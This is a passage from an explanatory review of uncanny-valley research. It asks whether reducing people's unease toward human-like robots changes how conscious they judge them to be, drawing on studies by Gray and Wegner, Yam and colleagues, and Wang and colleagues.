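# Does changing the discomfort people feel toward human-like machines change whether they see them as conscious?

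## The uncanny valley and how people judge that a machine is conscious

The uncanny valley is a proposed dip in how much people like robots, puppets and animated figures as these come close to looking human. A more human appearance makes them more appealing up to a point, but just short of a perfect likeness they cause unease, which researchers usually call eeriness. Since the early 2010s, psychologists have linked this unease to the judgement that a machine has a mind and can feel. It is less clear how that judgement changes when the unease does. Someone who grows more comfortable with a robot might see it as more conscious, less conscious, or the same as before. The question here is what people believe about a machine's inner life, and their ratings cannot establish whether any machine is actually conscious.

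### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed the uncanny valley in 1970 in an essay for an obscure Japanese journal, *Energy*. He called it *bukimi no tani*. The English phrase first appeared in a 1978 book on robots by Jasia Reichardt, according to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012), an interview with Mori. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the first English translation of the essay that he approved, describes a graph with human likeness on the horizontal axis and affinity, roughly a sense of warmth or closeness, on the vertical axis.

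An industrial robot arm is near the origin, because people hardly feel anything for it. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up the first hill. The line drops below zero close to the human end, and Mori put a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom. Someone who takes it for a real hand, shakes it, and feels a cold, limp grip loses all affinity for it. Beyond the valley, the line rises to a higher peak, where Mori put a healthy person.

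Mori thought that movement would make both the peaks and the valley more extreme. He put a corpse at the bottom of the valley for still things and the living dead in the deeper valley for moving ones. His real-life example was a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its smile turned creepy at half speed. He advised designers to aim for the first peak rather than risk trying to reach the second. He admitted that he had not thought deeply about the cause, but guessed, without referring to minds, that it was an instinct of self-preservation that protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses.

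Mori had no data and drew the graph from personal experience and conjecture, as Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) point out in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*. The idea has nonetheless appeared in thousands of articles, and Robertson complains in *No Place for Robots* that people now treat it almost as a law of nature.

### Measuring the unease

Mori coined the word *shinwakan* for the vertical axis. Translators first used "familiarity" and later "affinity", and researchers have never agreed on what to measure in its place. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) found 39 different self-report measures of feeling in 72 studies, plus 14 indirect measures, such as how long people look at a face or how quickly they categorize it.

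The simplest way to measure unease is to ask people about it. Schein and Gray (2015), in *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, scored uncanniness using the words creepy, unsettling, unnerved, uneasy and disgusting. Another common measure is Chin-Chang Ho and Karl MacDorman's eeriness index, in which participants place a figure between pairs of words such as "plain" and "weird", "predictable" and "eerie", or "ordinary" and "supernatural". Ho and MacDorman chose the pairs so that the score would not simply reflect how warm or attractive the figure seems.

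Many studies measure liking instead of eeriness, but liking is a poor substitute because the two can rise together. In an example from Diel and colleagues, a viewer can feel warmly toward the train conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express* and still find his animation uncanny. People may also find an android (a robot made to look closely like a person) more lifelike and familiar than an odd mechanical robot, even if the android seems eerie to them.

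Some researchers have measured the uncanny valley effect with ratings of how alive a figure looks or how much mind it has. A study that does this cannot show whether discomfort and perceived consciousness affect each other, because its measure of discomfort already includes judgements about consciousness. A useful test needs to score the two separately, and researchers have not yet shown that even the better eeriness scales can distinguish eeriness from ordinary fear or disgust.

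### How well established the effect is

Diel and colleagues pooled 247 effect sizes from their 72 studies. They expressed each as Hedges' g, which for most of the studies came from this formula:

g = (m₁ − m₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4df − 1))

m₁ and m₂ are the average ratings of two kinds of figure, and s is the average of their standard deviations. The last bracket corrects for small samples (df, the degrees of freedom, grows with the number of participants). A g of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The pooled result was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22. By convention, 0.8 or more counts as large.

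That number is probably too high. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that journals have published successes and left out failures. When the team dropped the 66 least precise effects, the average fell to 0.68. They also had to leave out 26 otherwise suitable studies because the papers gave too little information to calculate an effect, mainly when the result was not significant. But the distribution of p-values across the studies suggested a real effect rather than selective reporting alone. Overall, the effect seems moderate to large.

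Most of these comparisons test only part of Mori's curve. Some compare an android with a mechanical robot, which tests the fall into the valley, and others compare an android with a human being, which tests the climb out. The effect was about twice as large for the climb (1.34) as for the fall (0.64). Diel and colleagues attribute this largely to the use of liking scales, since people tend to prefer other people to machines whether or not the machines are eerie. Sampling error accounted for only about 1% of the variation among effects, so the result depends heavily on which pictures and questions a researcher picks. In the three studies that compared existing robots and characters using standardised images, the average effect was still 0.82 but was no longer statistically significant.

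Studies of real robots give much weaker support for the uncanny valley. Mara and colleagues collected 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants, all using the same questionnaire for human likeness and likeability. Liking rose with human likeness, then levelled off about three quarters of the way along the scale. It did not drop, but hardly any of the robots fell in the range where Mori predicted a drop. A third of the ratings were of NAO, a small humanoid that is easy to tell apart from a person. They concluded that Mori's central claim can "neither be rejected nor confirmed at this stage". They did reject his claim about movement, because movement had no effect on liking, though only 19 of their results came from static robots. Their analysis also has the drawbacks of using liking as the measure.

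More recent reviews of on-screen characters have not settled this. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) found that avatars of medium realism ranked as the eeriest, which fits an uncanny valley. But only five of its 13 studies measured eeriness, and none of the differences was significant. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025), a systematic review of 29 studies in which people interacted with animated characters, rated most of the research as weak to moderate in quality and found it unclear in most cases whether the effect was present.

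People do find some almost-human faces eerie, most reliably in pictures. The exact shape of Mori's curve is much less certain, but the question about consciousness requires only that some machines make people uneasy and that the unease can vary. The meta-analysis can't show how the unease relates to seeing minds in machines, because Diel and colleagues left out the best-known experiments on that point, which were not designed to reproduce a curve.

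### Experience and agency

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used an online survey to study what people mean when they attribute a mind to something. They collected 2,399 completed questionnaires. Respondents saw photos and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a grown woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each questionnaire, they compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities or on a personal judgement, such as which character they liked more. For example, a respondent might judge whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

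The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding which ratings rise and fall together, and found two groups. The first, which they called experience, or the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. The second, agency, included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for 8%. God scored high on agency and low on experience. In a commentary, Econlib noted that the robot scored virtually zero on experience and took this to mean that most people do not think it is conscious at all. That goes a little too far, because respondents only compared characters with one another. A score near zero puts the robot at the bottom of this list but doesn't show how much feeling, if any, people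 thought it had.

Later studies of robots mostly use ratings of experience to measure perceived consciousness. One reason is that philosophers who ask whether a being is conscious usually want to know whether it has subjective experience, such as pain, fear or pleasure. Another is that few survey respondents have a settled idea of "consciousness", but almost everyone understands the question of whether a robot can feel pain. The survey also gives some statistical support, because "consciousness" was one of the capacities that fell under experience. Agency would be a bad substitute because people can accept that a chess program plans without supposing that it feels anything.

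Still, the fit between experience and consciousness is loose. "Consciousness" ranked only eighth of the eleven capacities in how strongly it was tied to experience, and the group also includes personality and pride, which a robot might seem to have merely because it talks in a lively way. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that it was premature to conclude that people divide mental life into two parts. They think the survey may instead have captured how people think various beings differ from each other. For this report, the safest evidence comes from items about simple feelings, such as pain, fear and pleasure.

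### Four ways the feeling and the judgement could be connected

Suppose researchers make a robot less unsettling, perhaps by letting people spend more time with it, without saying anything about whether it can feel. They then ask people how much they think the robot can feel. The answers they should expect depend on how eeriness and perceived consciousness are connected, and there are four main possibilities.

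In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that human-like machines are unnerving because their appearance leads people to credit them with experience. On their account, crediting a machine with agency does not have this effect. If they are right, reducing people's discomfort should not change their ratings of the machine's consciousness, because the judgement causes the discomfort.

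**People stop seeing a mind as the unease arises.** In this account, the viewer first takes the android for a person, then notices something lifeless about it and stops attributing a mind to it. *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception* (Wang, Cheong and colleagues, 2020) calls this the dehumanization hypothesis and contrasts it with the idea that people are uneasy because they attribute a mind to the android. If the android becomes less unsettling because people continue to see a mind in it, they should rate it as more conscious than before, but if their unease falls for another reason, the ratings should not change.

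**One view is that a machine's appearance produces the discomfort, whatever people think about its mind.** A mismatch between human and artificial features, or a face with slightly wrong proportions, might be enough. Diel and colleagues also found strong effects for pictures of animals (an average g of 1.94, from four studies), which suggests that the reaction is not limited to imperfect copies of people. This doesn't rule out a role for perceived minds, since people believe that animals feel. If this view is right, reducing the discomfort should not change perceived consciousness, unless the change to the robot's looks also makes it seem more or less capable of feeling.

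How people feel about a machine might change how much mind they see in it, with liking raising it and discomfort lowering it. In the 2007 survey, the characters that people liked better also scored higher on both experience and agency. *Interactions With Robots* (Broadbent, 2017) describes an experiment in which German participants felt closer to a robot with a German name than to an identical one with a Turkish name, and also rated the German-named robot as more able to experience the world. Neither finding shows whether the feeling or the judgement came first, and a name could alter beliefs about a robot as easily as feelings toward it. If feelings do shape the judgement in this way, lowering discomfort should by itself raise perceived consciousness.

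Discomfort itself affects the judgement in only the last of these possible connections. Unchanged ratings would count against that connection, but would not show whether the unease came from seeing a mind or from the robot's looks. If the ratings rose, researchers would still have to show that people had not just stopped withdrawing the mind they had attributed to the robot. More than one connection could hold at once.

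Most experiments change what people believe about a machine's mind to see how this affects their discomfort. Yam (2021), for example, reasoned that if seeing more experience in a machine makes it more uncanny, getting people to see less should make it less uncanny. Such experiments can show that beliefs about a machine's mind affect discomfort, but to test the reverse, researchers have to change the discomfort without directly changing those beliefs, which is harder.

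## The view that seeing feelings in a machine causes the unease

According to Gray and Wegner, most people accept that a machine can calculate or carry out a plan, but assume that it feels nothing. People also tend to treat the ability to feel as part of the essence of being human. They think of essential qualities as fixed, so they don't expect a new face to give a machine feelings. A robot with expressive eyes seems to feel fear or pleasure, which conflicts with the viewer's idea of a machine. Gray and Wegner think this conflict unnerves people. Psychologists have found in several other areas that breaking a deep-rooted expectation causes unease.

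Later surveys support this view's starting point, that people generally believe machines don't feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a review of how people perceive minds in AI systems, concludes that people see some mind in them but less experience than agency. In one survey it describes, respondents gave every robot, even Sophia with her realistic human face, less experience than a human fetus, but they gave the robots more agency. Perceived experience also varied less across AI systems than perceived agency did, as we would expect if people believe that machines in general don't feel.

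If Gray and Wegner are right, a robot's human looks unsettle people at least partly because they make people see feeling in it. A machine that looks nothing like a person should also be unsettling if people believe it can feel. Because people expect other humans to feel, a person without feelings should be as disturbing as a machine that has them. Gray and Wegner mention psychopaths, and also philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no conscious experience. They tested each prediction in a separate experiment.

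### A robot, a supercomputer and a man

In the robot experiment, Gray and Wegner recruited 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a child-like robot from the University of Hertfordshire. Half saw its face, and the rest saw it from behind, where only wiring and electrical parts were visible. Participants then rated how "uneasy," "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They used the same scale to rate the robot's ability to feel pain and fear (experience) and to plan actions and exercise self-control (agency).

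People rated Kaspar as eerier from the front (1.77) than from behind (1.32), a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. They also rated it higher on experience when they saw its face (1.71 against 1.30), but not on agency (1.87 against 2.00, too small to treat as a real difference). Across all participants, those who saw more experience in the robot felt more uneasy, while agency ratings did not predict unease.

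To find out whether perceived experience could explain the effect of the face, Gray and Wegner used mediation analysis, a method that estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. It works in two steps. The first estimates how much the face raises perceived experience (a). The second estimates how much perceived experience raises eeriness among people who saw the same view of the robot (b). The product a × b is the indirect effect, and the Sobel test, which they used, divides it by its approximate standard error:

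Z = ab / √(b²sₐ² + a²s_b²)

Here sₐ and s_b are the standard errors of the two estimates. Their Z was 2.28, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. They concluded that perceived experience explains at least part of the unease.

The calculation cannot establish that conclusion. The camera angle changed the robot's whole appearance, so the face might have caused both the unease and the impression of feeling, without either affecting the other. The formula assumes that experience comes before eeriness. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that the method is correlational, and the experimenters also knew which video each person would see. Ratings were low even for the front view, where the average participant was less than slightly confident that Kaspar could feel and was barely uneasy. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent* (2025), a systematic review of the uncanny valley and trust, rates the study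 as methodologically weak because a single android cannot reveal a valley. That criticism is fair if the study is treated as a test of Mori's curve, but a link between feeling and unease could exist without a valley.

The supercomputer experiment removed the problem of looks by having 45 people (average age 19) read about a fictional machine called the Delta-Cray. One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful. Another read that it could feel some form of "hunger, fear and other emotions," and a third read that it could act independently, with self-control and the ability to plan ahead. This time the experimenters did not know who had read which description.

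The computer with feelings scored 3.27 for eeriness, against 1.22 for the ordinary one and 1.36 for the one that could plan. The difference between the feeling computer and the ordinary one is more than four standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Participants also believed the descriptions. They rated the feeling computer 4.53 out of 5 for experience, while almost everyone in the other two groups chose the lowest possible score (the average was 1.03). The planning computer scored 3.97 for agency, so participants believed that description too, but it didn't bother them.

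This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the Kaspar videos, because Gray and Wegner changed the belief themselves and gave people nothing to look at. It is less clear what the cause was, because a computer that gets hungry is a bizarre idea and people might feel uneasy about any claim that strange. Gray and Wegner concede that agency probably caused no alarm partly because it is familiar, since some machines already have plenty of it. They did not include a machine with an equally unfamiliar ability unrelated to feeling.

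Gray and Wegner checked whether words about feeling sound more human than words about planning. Another 28 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how well the two kinds of word describe typical humans and typical computers. Humans scored far higher than computers overall (7.20 against 1.26), but the gap was the same for both kinds of word. That removes one alternative explanation but poses a problem for the theory, because if people think machines lack feeling above all, the gap should have been wider for feeling. Gray and Wegner reply that people's explicit opinions differ from their intuitions. They cite an unpublished test in which participants associated the "human mind" more strongly with feeling than with agency, even though people asked directly said the opposite. That test was about human minds, though, and the theory also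 depends on a strong intuition about machines.

The 44 participants in the third group saw a picture of a man. Some read that he was quite normal, some that he could not plan or make goals, and some that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. The man without feelings scored 2.88 for eeriness, compared with 1.88 for the normal man and 1.98 for the man who could not plan. So perceived feeling raises unease about a computer but lowers it about a human. The view that feeling is creepy in itself could not explain both results, but the view that violated expectations cause the unease can.

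It also means that the effect of seeing less feeling in something depends on what the viewer thinks it is. Doubting that an android feels should calm people who regard it as a machine, but it could increase the unease of people who have started to regard it as a person. Gray and Wegner tested only clear cases, a computer and a man, and androids fall between the two.

They accept that odd facial features and other factors also contribute to the uncanny valley, and they call for tests with a wider range of robots. They also mention that monkeys show a similar reaction, which suggests that it does not always depend on seeing a mind. Karl MacDorman, who puts more weight on how a machine looks, has since challenged their account with an experiment.

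### Virtual characters and robots on paper

Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, studied the same idea with visible characters. They showed 92 participants a virtual reality scene, supposedly from a new chat program, in which two digital characters have an emotional conversation. According to ZME Science, a man and a woman complain about the heat in a virtual plaza, she talks about her lack of free time and a friend who is late, and he sympathizes.

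All participants watched the same recording but heard one of four cover stories, with about 23 people hearing each. The stories said that either people or computers were controlling the characters, and that the dialogue was either scripted or improvised by those controllers. People who thought they were watching two computers talk spontaneously found the characters eeriest. The groups did not differ significantly in how human or attractive they thought the characters looked, so a difference in looks can't explain the result.

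Stein and Ohler also found that human-controlled characters were eerier when their sympathy was scripted than when it was spontaneous. This resembles the result for the man without feelings. Again, people were uneasy when a human seemed to lack a feeling they expected, and when a machine seemed to have one.

This experiment doesn't separate feeling from agency as cleanly as the supercomputer experiment did. A computer that decides for itself to console someone is more independent than one reading out lines, and it may also seem to feel more. Stein and Ohler described the characters as autonomous, which is closer to agency, and relied on the emotional dialogue to suggest feeling. They named the effect the "uncanny valley of mind." Stein and MacDorman (2024), in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, later applied the name to the unease people feel as AI systems imitate human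 intelligence, emotion, empathy and creativity.

Stein and Ohler also explain the unease differently from Gray and Wegner. Stein and Ohler suggest that people see emotion and empathy as uniquely human, and that a machine that seems to have them threatens people's sense of being special. Both explanations put the belief that a machine has feelings before the unease. But Gray and Wegner's depends on expectations, which can change, so someone who spends years among machines that appear to feel might stop finding them strange. There is less reason to expect a threat to human uniqueness to fade with familiarity, and it might grow as machines become more convincing.

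In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (2020), Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues returned to written descriptions in four online experiments about a new generation of robots. In the experiment that compared all three kinds of robot, participants found the one that could feel the eeriest, followed by the one that could plan and control itself, and then the one that was merely a tool. In a later experiment, the difference between the feeling robot and the tool was large, at 1.08 standard deviations when the text did not say where the robot would work. The robot's gender did not change the pattern.

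The ranking supports the claim that feeling matters more than agency. But the planning robot was still eerier than the tool, whereas Gray and Wegner found no significant effect of agency, so it seems too strong to say that people don't mind agency in machines. The results may differ because a planning robot, which can also move about and act on its plans, is more disturbing to imagine than a planning computer.

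Appel and colleagues also found that the effect shrank when they told participants the robot would work in nursing. This is compatible with a theory about expectations, since people expect a nurse to care and may more readily accept feeling in a machine that does the job. But participants may also have seen more use for a feeling robot in nursing, and that usefulness could have offset some of their unease.

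Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale in two experiments, with their hypotheses and analyses publicly registered in advance. Participants read about a robot called Ellix that either could think and feel or was a simple tool. On a scale from 1 to 7, eeriness was 3.38 for the robot with a mind and 1.91 for the tool among 391 German speakers, and 3.78 and 2.40 among 617 Americans. Because the robot with a mind could both think and feel, the results can't show which ability made it eerier.

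The same experiments show how much the reaction depends on the person. In the German-speaking sample, the robot's mind added 2.00 points of eeriness for people with little affinity for technology and 0.97 for people with a lot of it. The corresponding figures for the Americans were 1.67 and 1.00. People who already disliked robots also reacted more strongly to the one with a mind. But a general tendency to see human qualities in objects, which might be expected to matter most if perceived minds drive the unease, made no significant difference in either experiment. (Grundke and colleagues had predicted that it would make people less uneasy.)

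The effect is less dependable when people watch a robot do something. Grundke (2023) points out in a doctoral dissertation, *Head and Heart*, that most studies of this kind have used short written texts. In two of the dissertation's experiments, with 559 and 396 participants, people watched videos of a human harming a robot. Grundke had predicted that a robot with more mental ability would cause more aversion. Instead, people were put off by a robot that seemed incompetent and failed at things, even though the human's interference caused the failures. In another dissertation, Ratajczyk found that appearance was the main influence on eeriness, while the match between a character's looks and its supposed mind affected how likable it seemed. A sentence about a robot's feelings probably has the most influence when readers have little other information about the robot.

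### Telling people that robots cannot feel

Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021), in *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*, tested whether persuading people that robots have no feelings would reduce their unease. They borrowed the term dehumanization from research on how people deny human qualities to one another. People sometimes liken others to animals, which denies them reason and self-control, and sometimes to machines, which denies them warmth and emotion. Yam and colleagues focused on the comparison with machines because emotion is part of experience.

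They first surveyed 299 Americans, who answered questions about their general attitudes and then watched the clip of Kaspar's face. People who agreed more with dehumanizing statements, such as "Some people deserve to be treated like animals," found Kaspar less eerie (a correlation of −0.20) and saw slightly less experience in it (−0.13). People who tended to see minds in nature and objects, for instance by agreeing that mountains have free will, found Kaspar somewhat eerier (0.13) and saw more experience in it (0.31).

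The dehumanization result supports the theory only weakly. The sample statement is about treating people like animals, which is not the kind of dehumanization Yam and colleagues set out to study. Their figures also imply that only about a fifth of the link between dehumanization and eeriness passed through perceived experience. People who agree that others deserve to be treated like animals may be harder to unsettle in general. The results for people who see minds everywhere fit the theory better, because most of the link with eeriness, though smaller, did pass through perceived experience.

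The main online experiment was preregistered and had 782 American participants. Half of them first read a short text saying that robots, however human they look, cannot feel love, desire, pain or pleasure, and that "robots are not conscious; there is nothing that it is like to be them." Philosophers often use the phrase "what it is like" to define subjective experience, so the text denied the kind of consciousness this report is about. The other half read nothing. Participants then saw Kaspar either from the front or with its mechanical parts showing, and rated its experience, agency and eeriness from 1 to 7.

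Yam and colleagues ran the hotel experiment over four days at the Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, which has more than 200 rooms and only 11 full-time human employees. They recruited 349 guests, all Japanese. A research assistant welcomed each guest and told half of them that robots cannot experience love, desire or any other emotion and are merely "cold silicon circuits." This spoken version did not mention consciousness. Each guest then checked in with either a humanoid or a non-humanoid robot receptionist, which gave instructions aloud while the guest chose options on a holographic display. Guests filled in the questionnaire afterwards.

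| Robot | Experience, no message | Experience, with message | Eeriness, no message | Eeriness, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, humanoid | 2.39 | 1.58 | 2.90 | 2.27 |
| Online, mechanical | 1.86 | 1.46 | about 1.8 | about 1.8 |
| Hotel, humanoid | 2.84 | 2.12 | 3.93 | 3.14 |
| Hotel, non-humanoid | 1.77 | 1.70 | about 3.0 | about 3.1 |

(The approximate figures follow from the overall averages that Yam and colleagues report, assuming groups of equal size.)

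In both experiments, the message made the humanoid robot seem less able to feel and less eerie. It had no significant effect on ratings of agency, so people did not simply rate the robot lower on everything. The hotel result is valuable because the guests needed to use a real robot to check in, and because they were in a country where people probably view robots more favorably than Americans do. The message did not make guests less satisfied with the robot.

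The results for the mechanical-looking robots are harder to interpret. In the online experiment, the message lowered perceived experience for the mechanical Kaspar from 1.86 to 1.46, but eeriness hardly changed. Perhaps it couldn't fall much further because it was already close to the bottom of the scale. Or perhaps a small amount of perceived feeling bothers people only when the machine also looks human. The supercomputer with feelings was eerie without looking human, but participants had rated its experience close to the maximum. At the hotel, the message did not significantly change how much feeling guests saw in the non-humanoid robot, so its steady eeriness score isn't evidence for or against the theory.

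Differences in eeriness between the humanoid and mechanical robots do not follow differences in perceived experience very closely. After reading the message online, people gave the two versions of Kaspar almost the same experience rating (1.58 and 1.46), yet rated the humanoid one about half a point eerier. Hotel guests who heard the message saw more feeling in the humanoid (2.12 against 1.70), but found the two almost equally eerie. If perceived feeling fully explained the eeriness, the difference in eeriness should have disappeared online and remained at the hotel.

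Yam and colleagues' own mediation analysis supports the same conclusion. In the online study, they estimated that perceived experience made the humanoid 0.14 points eerier than the mechanical robot when people had read nothing, and 0.03 points eerier when they had read the message. That drop of 0.11 was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.22). But the total gap in eeriness between the robots shrank by about half a point, so perceived experience accounts for roughly a fifth of the change. At the hotel, it accounts for 0.24 of about 0.9 points, a little over a quarter. The rest of the change came from something else, or from beliefs that the four questions about experience didn't measure.

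The message could have reduced unease in several ways. It firmly described the robot as a machine, and Yam and colleagues accept that this may have helped by removing doubt about what it was. At the hotel, the assistant also called the robots a mere means of improving the hotel's operation. Yam and colleagues suggest that thinking of a robot as an instrument might make it less unnerving, so the hotel guests received two possible treatments at once. In the online comparison, the control group read nothing, which is a simpler flaw. Giving that group a neutral paragraph about robots would have shown whether some of the benefit came just from being prepared for what they were about to see. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, a risk that Yam and colleagues acknowledge because their wording was so heavy-handed.

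Some people did not accept the message. Yam and colleagues asked hotel guests whether robots should have human rights, on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes). The average was 3.11 without the message and 2.03 with it, but some guests who heard it still favored rights for robots. In a small online pretest, 91 people rated the same idea out of 100 before and after reading the longer text, and the average fell from 18.38 to 12.71. The wording changed attitudes, but someone could oppose rights for robots for reasons unrelated to whether robots feel.

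### What the view implies about reducing discomfort

These experiments are good evidence that beliefs about a machine's feelings can affect how unsettling people find it. The evidence is strongest for written descriptions and weaker for robots that people can see, where perceived feeling seems to be one of several causes. Denying that a robot is conscious made people more comfortable with it, but that does not show that making people more comfortable would change how conscious they think it is.

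Yam and colleagues tested whether changing people's beliefs about a machine's feelings changes their unease. A test of the reverse would need to change the unease by some means that doesn't itself alter those beliefs, then measure whether the beliefs change too. A sedative, for example, would calm a nervous airline passenger without teaching them anything about the plane, whereas learning that turbulence can't break the wings would probably calm them by changing what they believe.

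If Gray and Wegner are right, the sedative should not change how much feeling people perceive in the robot. Discomfort and perceived feeling can still fall together, as they did in Sasebo, if people are reassured by being told that the robot doesn't feel. A company that reassured its customers this way would find them more relaxed and less inclined to think its robots conscious, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the relaxation had changed their minds.

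The expectation that machines don't feel could change instead. Gray and Wegner ask whether the uncanny valley might alter as people spend more time with sociable robots. If people gradually got used to the idea that some machines feel, their discomfort would fall, but they would still see as much feeling in the robot, or more, because they would no longer have a reason to resist the impression. This change may have already begun among the people with a strong affinity for technology in Grundke and colleagues' experiments, since a robot with a mind disturbed them less. It would be useful to know whether they believed in its mind as readily as the other participants did.

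The theory doesn't predict a fixed relationship between comfort and perceived consciousness. But suppose an intervention reduced only people's discomfort and gave them no new reason to think the robot could or couldn't feel. If their perception of its feelings still changed, that would count against the theory as a complete account.

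## The view that people feel unease when they stop seeing a mind

Gray and Wegner's participants rated Kaspar after the video ended, so their answers don't show how their impression of a mind developed while they watched. The dehumanization hypothesis, which Shensheng Wang, Scott Lilienfeld and Philippe Rochat proposed in a 2015 review, holds that viewers first see a mind in an android, then see less of one within about a second, and that this change unsettles them. In Emory Magazine's *Uncanny Robots*, Wang contrasts the hypothesis with the idea that people attribute a mind in one step.

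The hypothesis draws on research into how people perceive faces. People can detect a face in about a tenth of a second. In 2011, Wheatley and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and found that human and doll faces both set off the early response typical of faces, but only human faces produced a response that continued beyond about 400 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the brain first registers a face and then checks whether it belongs to a being with a mind. Because people readily see minds in many kinds of objects, they may credit a face with one as soon as they detect it, before the check is complete.

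If the dehumanization hypothesis is right, an android should look most alive at first glance and less alive as people keep looking. Wang and colleagues argue that Gray and Wegner's theory implies the opposite, because viewers would first assume that an android has no mind and only gradually see one. But Gray and Wegner made no claim about timing. In their theory, people feel uneasy because they see feeling in something they believe is a machine, and that could happen quickly or gradually. If androids do look less alive over time, that would therefore support the dehumanization hypothesis without refuting Gray and Wegner's theory.

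Wang and colleagues also object that Gray and Wegner don't explain why seeing a mind is eerie mainly in things that look very human. Pets, cartoon characters and mechanical-looking robots rarely bother anyone. Pets are easy to explain, since people expect animals to feel, but cartoon characters are harder. The dehumanization hypothesis, in turn, has trouble explaining why readers found the supercomputer that could feel hunger and fear very eerie. Nobody could have mistaken it for a person, so readers had no earlier impression of a mind to give up.

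### How alive a face looks in the first second

In their first study, Wang and colleagues showed 58 Emory University undergraduates color photographs of 19 people, 25 androids and 13 mechanical-looking robots. Each face appeared for 100 milliseconds in the first round, 500 in the second and 1,000 in the third. After each face, the students rated how alive it looked, from 1 (not alive) to 6 (alive), with no time limit.

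The androids' average rating fell from 3.14 after 100 milliseconds to 2.44 after 500, a large drop. The rating after 1,000 milliseconds, 2.37, was not significantly lower than at 500. Ratings of human faces hardly changed (5.07, 4.90 and 4.93), and neither did those of mechanical robots (1.13, 1.08 and 1.08). The pattern held when the researchers allowed for differences between photographs and between participants, so a few odd pictures can't account for it. The timing of the drop also roughly fits a check that starts around 400 milliseconds.

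Longer exposure also meant more repetition, because every student saw the rounds in order from shortest to longest. By the third round, they were seeing each android for the third time. Wang and colleagues chose this order so that a long look at a face would not influence the rating given after a later, shorter look. The order prevents that, but it is unclear whether the ratings fell because students looked for longer or because they had seen the faces before. Showing each duration to a different group would have separated the two explanations.

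The early rating might also reflect doubt. An average of 3.14 is close to the middle of the scale, where people might put a face they haven't seen well enough to identify. The average could also combine high ratings from people who took an android for a person with low ratings from people who didn't. Human and mechanical faces were easy to recognize even at 100 milliseconds, so doubt would have affected mainly the androids. On this reading, many viewers were unsure at first and then saw that the face was a robot's, rather than attributing a mind to it and later changing their judgment.

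The biggest gap between the results and the hypothesis is that Wang and colleagues asked whether the faces looked alive, not whether they seemed able to feel pain or fear. Following earlier work on faces, they used "alive" as a stand-in for having a mind, but someone in a deep coma is alive and may feel nothing. Students could also have treated the question as "Is this a photo of a real person?" and given much the same answers. The experiment shows that androids look less alive on a longer look, but we can only infer that they also seem less conscious.

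Even after a full second, the androids still looked more alive than the mechanical robots (2.37 against 1.08). Wang and colleagues accept that viewers still see some mind in an android, though less than at first. But what remains could be enough to produce the conflict that Gray and Wegner describe, in which a face still seems somewhat alive even though people now know it belongs to a machine. The first study can't show whether unease comes from the reduction or from what remains, because it did not measure unease.

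### Filtering the faces

The second study measured both. Wang and colleagues expected that if they made it harder to look closely at the android, viewers would have less reason to stop seeing a mind in it and would find it less uncanny. They therefore filtered the photographs. One filter kept only fine detail, such as edges and skin texture, and the other kept only the overall layout of the face, leaving it blurred. All the pictures were now grayscale and equally bright.

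Twenty-two students saw the fine-detail version and another 22 saw the coarse one. Both groups also rated the unfiltered faces. In the filtered condition, the longer presentations showed the normal face for 100 milliseconds, so that viewers could form a first impression, and then the filtered version for the remaining 400 or 900 milliseconds. After the three rounds of "alive" ratings, the students saw each face again for one second and rated how uncanny it made them feel, from 1 to 6.

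| Android faces | Alive, 100 ms | Alive, 500 ms | Alive, 1,000 ms | Uncanny, 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, unfiltered | 3.46 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 4.39 |
| First group, fine detail only after 100 ms | 2.69 | 3.03 | 2.97 | 3.99 |
| Second group, unfiltered | 3.52 | 2.90 | 2.65 | 4.07 |
| Second group, coarse detail only after 100 ms | 2.80 | 3.02 | 3.00 | 3.83 |

With unfiltered faces, the "alive" ratings fell as before. With either filter, they did not fall, and the androids became less uncanny by a statistically significant amount in both groups (0.40 points in the first and 0.24 in the second). Wang and colleagues conclude that the unease is tied to the fall in how alive the face looks.

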